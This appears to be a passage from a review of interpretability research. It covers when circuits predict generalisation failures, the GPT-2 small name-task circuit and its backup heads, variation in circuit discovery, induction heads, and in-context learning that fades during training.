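When similar networks were available for comparison, a network's training settings predicted its behaviour better than anything measured inside it. The random test was also fairly easy, because a third of the networks had one layer, and those never had a hierarchical head and never learned the nesting rule. The other test is closer to a situation where internal evidence would be useful. In that test, the attention patterns did clearly better than guessing, but the training settings did not. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, although they did not use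 the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only moving "does" gives a correct question.

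Here the telltale pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and its presence predicted, with a score of 0.76, which models would follow the main-clause rule. This link is harder to explain than the one in the bracket networks because the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in familiar sentences, so the pattern would suit either rule.

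### When prediction and ablation disagree

Ablating these heads made almost no difference in the question-forming models, though it should have weakened the rules the heads predict if the heads carried out those rules. Li and colleagues tried two kinds of ablation on the 59 models with such a head. The average change on unfamiliar sentences was less than one percentage point with either kind, and all 59 models remained perfect on familiar sentences.

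The researchers ablated every head in the bracket networks by forcing it to spread its attention evenly. The effect depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a network had. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the remaining positions. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. Ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less, but it made those with sign-matching heads follow it more. The sign-matching heads had therefore been reducing how often networks followed the rule, even though their presence predicts that a network follows it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

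This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar sequences. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar sequences, which is the information a forecast would use, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The results differ because heads can change their behaviour on new inputs. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar sequences consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiments show that a predictive pattern can work against the behaviour it predicts, but they don't show that the heads behind the forecasts usually did.

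The effect of ablation on familiar inputs was also a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, but substantially changed many networks' answers on unfamiliar ones. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together perfectly. The correlation may be low partly because ablation changed so few familiar answers that there was little to compare. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for ablation on familiar inputs but are unreliable on new ones. A component that seems unimportant in ordinary tests may therefore still determine how a network fails, as neuron C did in the invented network that found the larger of two numbers.

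### A leftover shortcut

Eighteen networks judged the unfamiliar sequences by their first bracket rather than by either rule. They accepted sequences that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one. About 55% of the test sequences began with a closing bracket, so the networks' answers matched the nesting rule about 55% of the time, which could easily look like random guessing. Li and colleagues recognised the shortcut because the networks gave nearly identical answers to individual sequences.

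None of these networks can have used this shortcut alone on familiar sequences, because they scored at least 99% on them. The shortcut would accept every valid sequence, since those all begin with an opening bracket, but also about half of the invalid ones, so its accuracy would be about 75%.

Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early in training, when the network learns to check the opening symbol. They think the network then develops a better method that overrides this check on familiar inputs but not on new ones. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with those settings. With weight decay, every one-layer network followed the equal-count rule, and the penalty may have removed a circuit that no longer helped. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to use the shortcut for a time during training. But the researchers identified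 the shortcut from the networks' answers, and have not located the circuit they think produces it.

### Simplified descriptions that mislead

An explanation can also go wrong because researchers simplify a network before interpreting it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of two-layer transformers. The transformers had been trained to predict each closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The transformers themselves made no errors on familiar arrangements and very few on new ones, but were only about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

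The networks appeared to work out the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to find the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified how the second layer decides where to attend. For each position, an attention head compares a list of numbers with the lists for earlier positions. The researchers kept only the directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often failed where the original succeeded, so researchers relying on it would have predicted failures that the original did not have.

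A different simplification misled in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its top choice. This version matched the original on familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Someone using it to look for failures would have missed some of the original's mistakes, which happened because the head also attended to other positions, even when its top choice was right.

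The directions with the most variation seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even. Those facts are often enough for familiar sequences, but unfamiliar ones may depend on finer distinctions. Including unfamiliar sequences when choosing the directions might help, but some distinctions that matter for generalisation may always account for little of the variation.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer networks that they trained on Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, three programming languages the networks had not seen. The effect was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. When they simplified one head that seemed to copy such words, the network still gave the original answer 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting within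 Java made no clear difference, possibly because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. They simplified only one part of the network at a time in all these experiments, and they suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

### Predicting from causes and from correlations

Gao and colleagues could derive from the bracket averages in a single network which inputs would fail and what the wrong answers would be. Li and colleagues used the hierarchical heads, but could estimate only which of two known rules a network would probably follow, and only after comparing many networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they had already measured. They describe their work as a proof of concept, and in their networks a single test on )( would have been much quicker than examining the attention.

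Their approach has the advantage of not requiring a correct explanation. A pattern can be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause the behaviour and nobody knows why the two occur together. But the link may weaken when conditions change. The score for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on networks with unfamiliar training settings. A developer with one very large model also has no collection of similar models to compare it with. Even a reliable warning sign doesn't show what to repair. Removing a sign-matching head would have made some networks follow the nesting rule more closely, even though the presence of such a head suggested that a network followed it.

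A causal explanation is more useful for repairs and for finding specific failures, provided it is correct for the inputs in question. Gao and colleagues could check their explanation in minutes by running the network on a longer list, but researchers can't do that for inputs they haven't thought of. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which causal features of language models predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal features did.

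## Choosing the right name: a circuit in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues trained their bracket-closing network to be easy to read. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an ordinary language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) worked out how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They predicted a failure from the circuit they found and confirmed it, but the model failed less often than their description of the circuit implied.

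The right answer is "Mary". Each sentence names the giver (John) twice and the recipient (Mary) once, and the model has to continue with the recipient's name. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The recipient's logit was higher than the giver's in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the average difference was 3.56. Among all possible next words, not just the two names, the model gave the recipient's name an average probability of 49%.

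The model could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that it does roughly this.

### From the repeated name to the answer

They worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced its output with the value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change travel only along one chosen path through the network. This form of patching, called path patching, shows which later components depend on which earlier ones. The main steps are:

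1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
2. Six more heads detect the repeat by a longer route. Two of them copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". The other four, called induction heads, use that copy at the second "John" to find where the name appeared before.
3. At the final "to", four inhibition heads collect this information from the second "John" and use it to steer later heads away from that name.
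4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to into the output. Because the inhibition heads steer them away from "John", they attend mostly to "Mary".

The inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for the place where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with different names or with the names in a different order. A negative logit difference means that the model now prefers the giver:

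| Signal about the name | Correct place | Reversed place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the information about where the repeated name appeared made the model choose the wrong name, but reversing the information about which name was repeated did not. The model therefore depends more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself.

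Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the training penalty for wrong predictions.

### The backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers and added them to the circuit, bringing the total to 26 heads. Four of the backups behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others are more varied. The negative heads also changed, and one of them began to favour the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work with parts missing because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off.

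Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads don't switch on at all. Ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that starts up when another is lost from one that responds to it all the time. They therefore varied the upstream signal by degrees and found that a later component's contribution often followed a straight line:

contribution = own effect + slope × strength of the upstream signal

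Suppose a head's own effect is 3 and its slope is −2. It contributes 1 when the signal is at full strength and 3 when the signal is gone. The head follows the same formula throughout, although it appears to start compensating when the signal is lost. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. Of the ten heads in the GPT-2 small circuit that their method could test, seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

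Most of their evidence comes from larger models judging whether statements are true, and three of the ten heads did not fit. But if they are right, researchers could find backup heads in the intact model by looking for heads that counteract others. Ablating a component would then remove both its contribution and the opposition to it, so the fall in performance would understate how much the component contributed.

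### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness:** With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's.
- **Completeness:** If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the name movers. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.
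- **Minimality:** Every head had some set of other heads whose removal made it matter, by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The faithfulness score is not very informative by itself. A smaller circuit, with only 13 of the 26 heads and no backup or negative name movers, matched the full model at least as closely as the 26-head circuit did, but it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The worst cases for the 26-head circuit involved heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not identify what was missing.

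They also left the MLP layers in place throughout. Ablating all of them except the first made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, so an explanation that covers only attention heads is incomplete.

### A failure derived from the circuit

The circuit relies on only one of the two names being repeated. Wang and colleagues broke this condition by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John hands something over. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

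| Sentences | Average logit difference | Giver preferred to recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The error rate rose more than thirtyfold, and the control shows that the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers had predicted which inputs would cause errors and which wrong name the model would favour. They concede that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, with enough effort. They also noticed that the inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", behaviour their analysis had not covered.

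Under the simple rule, the model would discard both names and have no basis for choosing between them, so it should be wrong about half the time. But the model still preferred the right name in about 77% of the sentences.

### Why the model did not fail as predicted

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined this discrepancy. They used sentences that mentioned Mary twice, like those of Wang and colleagues, and others that mentioned her three times. On their reading of the rule, three mentions should make the model answer "John", because Mary is now the most repeated name. They ran both the full model and the isolated circuit, with everything outside it ablated, and measured the average logit difference:

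| Sentences | Full model | Isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Recipient mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Recipient mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The full model did worse than on the original sentences but still favoured the right name. Counting only the two names, a logit difference of 2.12 gives the right one a probability of about 89%, and 1.23 gives about 77%.

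The isolated circuit did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. Wang and colleagues had found this one using sentences in which only John was repeated, so it included connections to the repeat-detecting heads from the second "John" but not from later mentions of "Mary". Ablating everything else therefore removed the information that Mary was also repeated, which the full model keeps, so the circuit suppressed only John.

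The same research could thus have led someone to predict wrongly that the model would fail completely, based on the rule in words, or that its performance would hardly drop, based on the isolated circuit. Drori's pruned circuits had the opposite problem from this isolated circuit, since they failed where the full network succeeded.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit that the full model uses on the new sentences, and found that it contained the same 26 heads. Adding only 10 connections for the second mention of Mary, and another 10 for the third, brought the circuit's logit difference to between 76% and 80% of the model's. The added connections make the answer worse, because they lead the inhibition heads to suppress Mary as well as John. One inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but two others still attended mainly to the second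 "John".

This explains why the model got worse without failing completely. Wang and colleagues had identified the right heads, but the rule treated suppression as all or nothing, whereas the heads weigh one name against the other. Why one name outweighs the other is less clear. The model did better when Mary's name came first, and Nainani and colleagues found an early head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. They left a fuller explanation of the model's choice for later work.

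### A feature that tracked failure without causing it

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for signs of failure inside GPT-2 small. They gave the model 300 sentences of the same kind, and it failed on 61. They examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity using only a few of its features at a time. The autoencoder had 24,576 features, each with an automatically written label.

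One feature, labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, was on average 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. This seemed to be because in some sentences John gave Mary "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of these sentences and 7.5% of the others. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first supposed that the word "keys" activated the wrong concept, which then interfered with choosing a name.

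They tested this idea in three ways:

- They removed the feature's contribution from the model's activity on the 45 sentences about keys. If it had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. It went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two.
- They compared how well different measurements predicted failure, scored by the chance of ranking a random failed sentence above a random successful one. The feature alone scored 0.839 and the best 100 features together scored 0.927. The model's plain internal activity, without the autoencoder, scored 0.929.
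- They repeated the study with sentences generated from five random seeds. The model failed on 75% to 93% of the sentences about keys every time, but this feature was the strongest sign of failure in only one of the five runs.

The feature was therefore a good detector of the phrase "the keys", which was associated with failure for some other reason. The cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several features together, since the researchers removed only one feature at one layer. Sorting the wrong answers by object would have revealed the problem without examining the model's internal activity.

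It is unclear whether the model was choosing the wrong name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as right only if the first word the model wrote was the recipient's name. A continuation such as "the" would count as a failure even if the model gave Mary a much higher probability than John. Their overall accuracy of 79.7% is therefore not comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, and the name circuit might be working normally in many of these failures.

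### Different examples, different circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Researchers have since written programs that automate the search. These programs score each connection by its effect on the answer, average the scores over a set of example sentences and keep the highest-scoring connections. The resulting circuit depends heavily on the examples.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated an exact importance score for every connection in GPT-2 small on the name task. A connection's score varied widely from one sentence to the next, even among sentences of the same kind. The faster approximations that most searches use added further errors. Drawing a new sample of sentences, paraphrasing them or changing the search settings could produce a very different circuit.

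Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a separate circuit for each of seven versions of the name task, including passive sentences, sentences with three people and sentences with single letters instead of names. They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small, and in every pair at least one circuit did noticeably worse on the other version than that version's own circuit. Both circuits did worse when the pair was names and letters. On letters, the circuit found from names recovered 56% of the model's performance, compared with 83% for the circuit found from letters. On names, the letter circuit recovered 60%, compared with 73% for the name circuit.

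These two circuits had an overlap of 0.30, where 1 means they contain exactly the same connections. This is low, but even circuits found from two halves of the same set of examples overlapped by only 0.58.

Some of the differences may come from a poor search for circuits rather than different mechanisms in the model. One circuit, found from active sentences that name the giver first, recovered 85% of the performance on passive sentences, while the circuit found from passive sentences recovered only 52%. The result for letters is more convincing because a slower method, which tests each connection directly, also found a large loss in both directions.

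A circuit with a good faithfulness score can also combine several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed sentences from the name task with sequences to be continued, the search returned a single circuit. In GPT-2 small, 98% of that circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the circuits found for the two tasks separately. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture might have interpreted the circuit as a single mechanism.

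*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method that reduces the variation between samples of similar sentences, but it attributes the effect of rewording to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different templates. However, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) finds very similar circuits for two templates in Pythia, another language model. One difference may arise because one template contains the word "to" twice, so the model has to find the second one.

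This can be reconciled with the 26 reused heads, because two sentences can use the same heads but connect them differently. The methods also differed. Nainani and colleagues started from an existing circuit and asked what they had to add, while Rai and colleagues started from scratch and compared individual connections.

The circuit may also change when the model is retrained. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads that met each of two fixed thresholds on the name task. At the stricter threshold, this set had four heads in GPT-2 small but only two or three in each of five copies that other researchers had trained from different random seeds.

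### Certifying that a circuit is stable

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to guarantee that small changes to the examples would not change the circuit. The method runs an existing search 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the example set, and keeps only the connections that the search selects consistently. It can prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any examples, up to a certain number in total, would not change these choices.

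For the name task in GPT-2 small, they used 100 sentences. Each run deleted a sentence with a probability of 95%, leaving about five, and a connection had to be selected more than 90% of the time. These two settings determine the number of changes covered:

log(1.5 − 0.90) / log(0.95) = 9.96, rounded down to 9

The certified circuit and the best circuit from the ordinary search both gave the right name on every test sentence of the same kind, but the certified one had 58% fewer connections. On sentences with distracting clauses, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one or slightly more accurate, with 40% fewer connections.

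The guarantee covers nine changes to a set of 100 sentences, while replacing the names with letters would change all 100. It also covers only which connections the method selects, not whether they describe what the model does on other inputs. If every example repeats only one name, a search can consistently leave out the connections that matter when both names are repeated. The certified circuit is also hard to understand, because it keeps about 13% of the model's 32,491 connections, or roughly 4,200, and the method doesn't explain what any of them do.

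## Learning from the prompt: an ability that can fade during training

The name circuit in GPT-2 small includes induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of a word. They are better known for the simpler task of continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text. This is the best-understood form of in-context learning, a model's ability to use the prompt to do something new without changing its weights. For example, a model given a few English words with invented translations may be able to supply the right translation when one of the words reappears. In small networks, in-context learning can appear during training and then disappear while the training loss keeps improving.

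### Two heads that continue a pattern

An induction head needs help from another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", with each word as one token. The first head looks back one place from every position and adds what it finds to the running sum there:

| Position | Token | Added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing |
| 2 | Dursley | "comes after Mrs" |
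| 3 | met | "comes after Dursley" |
| 4 | Mrs | "comes after met" |

At position 4, the induction head attends to position 2, which is marked "comes after Mrs", and copies the token there, raising the logit for "Dursley". This method works for any repeated sequence, even random tokens. It also leads to a particular mistake, because the head raises the logit for "Dursley" even when the next word should be "Potter".

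Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saw this mistake in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once induction heads had formed, their models were better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". They found this by comparing losses before and after the heads formed, so the result supports the mechanism but wasn't a forecast.

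### How suddenly the heads form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed. That corresponds to giving the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed them, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

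To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the model design so that a single head could match the current token against the token before each earlier position. If so, one-layer models should now learn from context too. They did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. The researchers had used the mechanism to predict correctly when an ability would appear, rather than when it would fail.

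Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence by type of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention heads only | Small, with MLP neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, mostly correlational |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation, which they did not try on their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later ablated induction heads in somewhat larger models. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on sequences of artificial tokens, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. As Barez and colleagues point out,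 such a test shows only that the finished model needs the heads, not that their formation caused the ability to develop.

The sudden change also has a gradual cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training rather than concentrated around the jump. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that when the weights of induction heads were reset during training, the model tended to learn the heads again from the same data. A lasting loss probably requires training data that favours some other method.

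### Damage from repeated text

Repeating part of the training data can favour memorising. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared only once, and the other 10% from a small sample repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as badly as a model half its size. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny one thousands of times, did less harm.

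They explain with rough figures why a model would give up so much. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2, and memorised text a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated text uses up half the model's capacity, the average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is still slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising even though the model gets worse at everything else. A sample repeated only a few times is too large to memorise, and a tiny sample takes up little of the model's capacity.

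Repeated training data harmed copying most. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, models copied as badly as models a third of their size, although their overall loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. On the test for induction heads, which measures whether a head attends to the token that came after the current one the last time it appeared, the average reduction in effective size was 32%, though the paper elsewhere gives it as half. Copying suffered disproportionately at every level of repetition, but induction heads did so only at some.

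Partway through the word "unDursleyish", a two-layer model trained on unrepeated text gave the next piece, "ley", a probability of 68%, while a similar model trained on repeated text gave it 0.4%. In one two-layer model, a head that relies on particular word combinations stored in its weights seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. But the researchers couldn't tell whether induction heads generally became less active or other heads interfered with them. They linked the damage to induction heads after measuring it, and the evidence for that link is still correlational.

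Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with training lengths closer to current practice. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for one with 344 million. At its worst, the larger model was only as good as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. The paper also found the same peak in harm at moderate repetition in linear regression, which has no attention heads, so a circuit isn't needed to explain the peak. But regression can't explain why copying suffers more than other abilities. Repeating the whole data set is much less harmful than repeating a small part many times. The paper cites earlier work in which up to about four passes through all the data did almost no harm.

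### Fading while the training loss improves

In-context learning can also fade when the training data stays the same and in-context learning would still work. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on images of handwritten characters (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023). Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

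To tell these methods apart, the researchers gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each test sequence, so that only the context indicated the right answer. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. A previous study with the same set-up stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, but Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs to 50 million steps.

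| Change to the experiment | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect |
| Wider network | higher peak, slower decline |
| More characters | higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings of each character | higher peak at first, but faster decline |
| Some characters moderately more common | much later peak, slow decline |
| A few characters extremely common | ability never appears |
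| Moderate penalty on large weights | no decline in the time tested |

The researchers tried the penalty because of grokking, in which weight decay helps a general method replace a memorised one. They thought it might also keep a general method from being replaced. It did, which suggests that learning from context needs smaller weights than memorising the labels. The decline returned when the penalty was too strong. The penalty helped when applied to the MLP layers, where other research has located stored facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. These results are evidence that the two methods compete, but they don't show how one replaces the other.

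### What takes over

Two years later, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a two-layer network without MLP neurons. Each sequence now had two labelled images followed by a third to label. The method that took over used both memory and context. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and Y always has 25. In a test sequence, the labels are swapped, so X appears with 25 and Y with 24, and the network has to label X.

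- A network that learns from context answers 25.
- A network that uses the mixed method answers 24. It remembers that 24 belongs to X, but can give this answer only because 24 appears somewhere in the sequence.

The trained networks barely beat chance when the right label was missing from the sequence, so they weren't relying on memory alone. When the labels were swapped, the networks followed the context early in training but eventually followed memory every time.

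Both methods use the same second layer, whose heads attend to a label in the sequence and copy it to the output. The first layer determines how they locate that label. While the network learns from context, first-layer heads attend to the previous position and attach each image to the label after it, which makes the second-layer heads induction heads. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead. The second-layer heads then attend to the label that was paired in training with the image being labelled, regardless of which image that label is next to in the current sequence.

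To test this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. The network's behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network stopped shifting from one method to the other.

The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all, even though it later fades. Networks learned very slowly from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve, but they learned quickly when they started with the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. So the two methods help each other as well as compete, which the paper's title calls "coopetition". However, in-context learning never appeared in networks that had already fully learned the mixed method.

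### Predicting when the ability lasts

Singh and colleagues summarised this in a small mathematical model. Leaving out the details, the quantity that training minimises is

(error of in-context method + μ) × (error of mixed method) + penalty for using both

The in-context method is quicker to learn. If μ is above zero, some loss remains even when that method is perfect, and training can remove this loss only by learning the mixed method. The penalty then makes the in-context method fade. If μ is zero, a perfect in-context method brings the whole product to zero, so there is no pressure to switch.

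In the experiment, μ corresponds to the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character. This difficulty doesn't affect memory in the same way, because each character's label never changes. The researchers therefore predicted that in-context learning would last if the matching image in the sequence was identical to the one the network had to label. It did in the two-layer network. In a 12-layer network, the ability had begun to fade with different drawings but showed no sign of fading with identical ones.

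This is a good prediction from mechanism because it specified both a change to the training data and its effect. But the 2023 paper had suggested that imperfect matching might cause the fading before anyone had traced the circuit. The surviving ability may also be narrower, because finding an identical image is easier than recognising another drawing of the same character. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes a similar risk when developers fine-tune language models with examples in the prompt. Always choosing examples close to the question led to more blind copying than choosing a contrasting set. The contrasting set best preserved both memory and learning from context.

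### Predicting the change without a circuit

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicted fading without looking at the weights. In one of its tasks, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next one. Of the two ideal strategies, the memorising strategy assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, while the generalising strategy estimates the mixture from the draws. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and a new urn produces 7 red balls and 3 black. The memorising strategy picks the first urn and gives red a probability of 90%. The generalising strategy gives red 67%, which is much closer if the new urn is 70% red.

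Wurgaft and colleagues treat a network's answer as a weighted average of the two strategies. The weights depend on how well each strategy fits the training data and how complex it is:

log-odds of memorising = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data than generalising does, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity from how far a compression program could shrink each strategy's code and data. The formula's three adjustable numbers are γ, α and an exponent used in calculating ΔK. Early in training N is small, so ΔK dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the first term overtakes ΔK and the network switches to memorising. The two circuits in modular addition involve the same kind of trade-off, except that here the general method comes first.

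The formula also predicts when the switch happens:

N = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1 / (1 − α))

With more urns, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage shrinks, so the switch should happen later. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the switch take four times as long to happen. The measured delay grew faster than the number of urns, although the last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve. If training is varied enough that the two strategies give nearly the same answers, the switch might never happen.

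After fitting the three numbers on some training runs, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' answers in others. For linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the answers on average. The formula is more precise about timing than anything Singh and colleagues derived from their circuit, but a researcher must write down the competing strategies in advance. Someone who listed only learning from context and pure memory would have missed the mixed method that took over in the two-layer network. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested their predictions on the kind of sequences used in training, whereas the harm from fading appears on new tasks.

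*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) questions whether two strategies compete. On its account, a network always moves towards memorising, but first learns a rough version of the memorising solution, much as the first few terms of a series approximate the full sum. This rough version happens to resemble the general method, so the network seems to lose an ability when it is only fitting its training data more exactly. Both accounts predict fading, but only the competition account includes a separate general method that a developer could protect.

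### Language models trained on ordinary text

In 2023, Singh and colleagues suspected that ordinary language delays fading because it has many different words, some much more common than others. Studies from 2026 of language model versions saved during training found temporary losses but not the steady decline seen in the small networks.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on made-up word endings. One prompt defines "-or" as big, "-um" as one and "-nak" as many, and includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um". The model must then complete "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example writes "wug-or-um". The researchers blocked attention to different parts of the prompt to see which part controlled the answer. In OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, the controlling part changed from the example to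 the word "many" between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The ability therefore grew with training, and the way the model used its prompt changed long before its score improved. This change briefly reversed in a larger version of the same model, with control returning to the example, and in an older OLMo model control switched back and forth repeatedly. Of 16 other series of saved models, 11 never reached the researchers' accuracy threshold.

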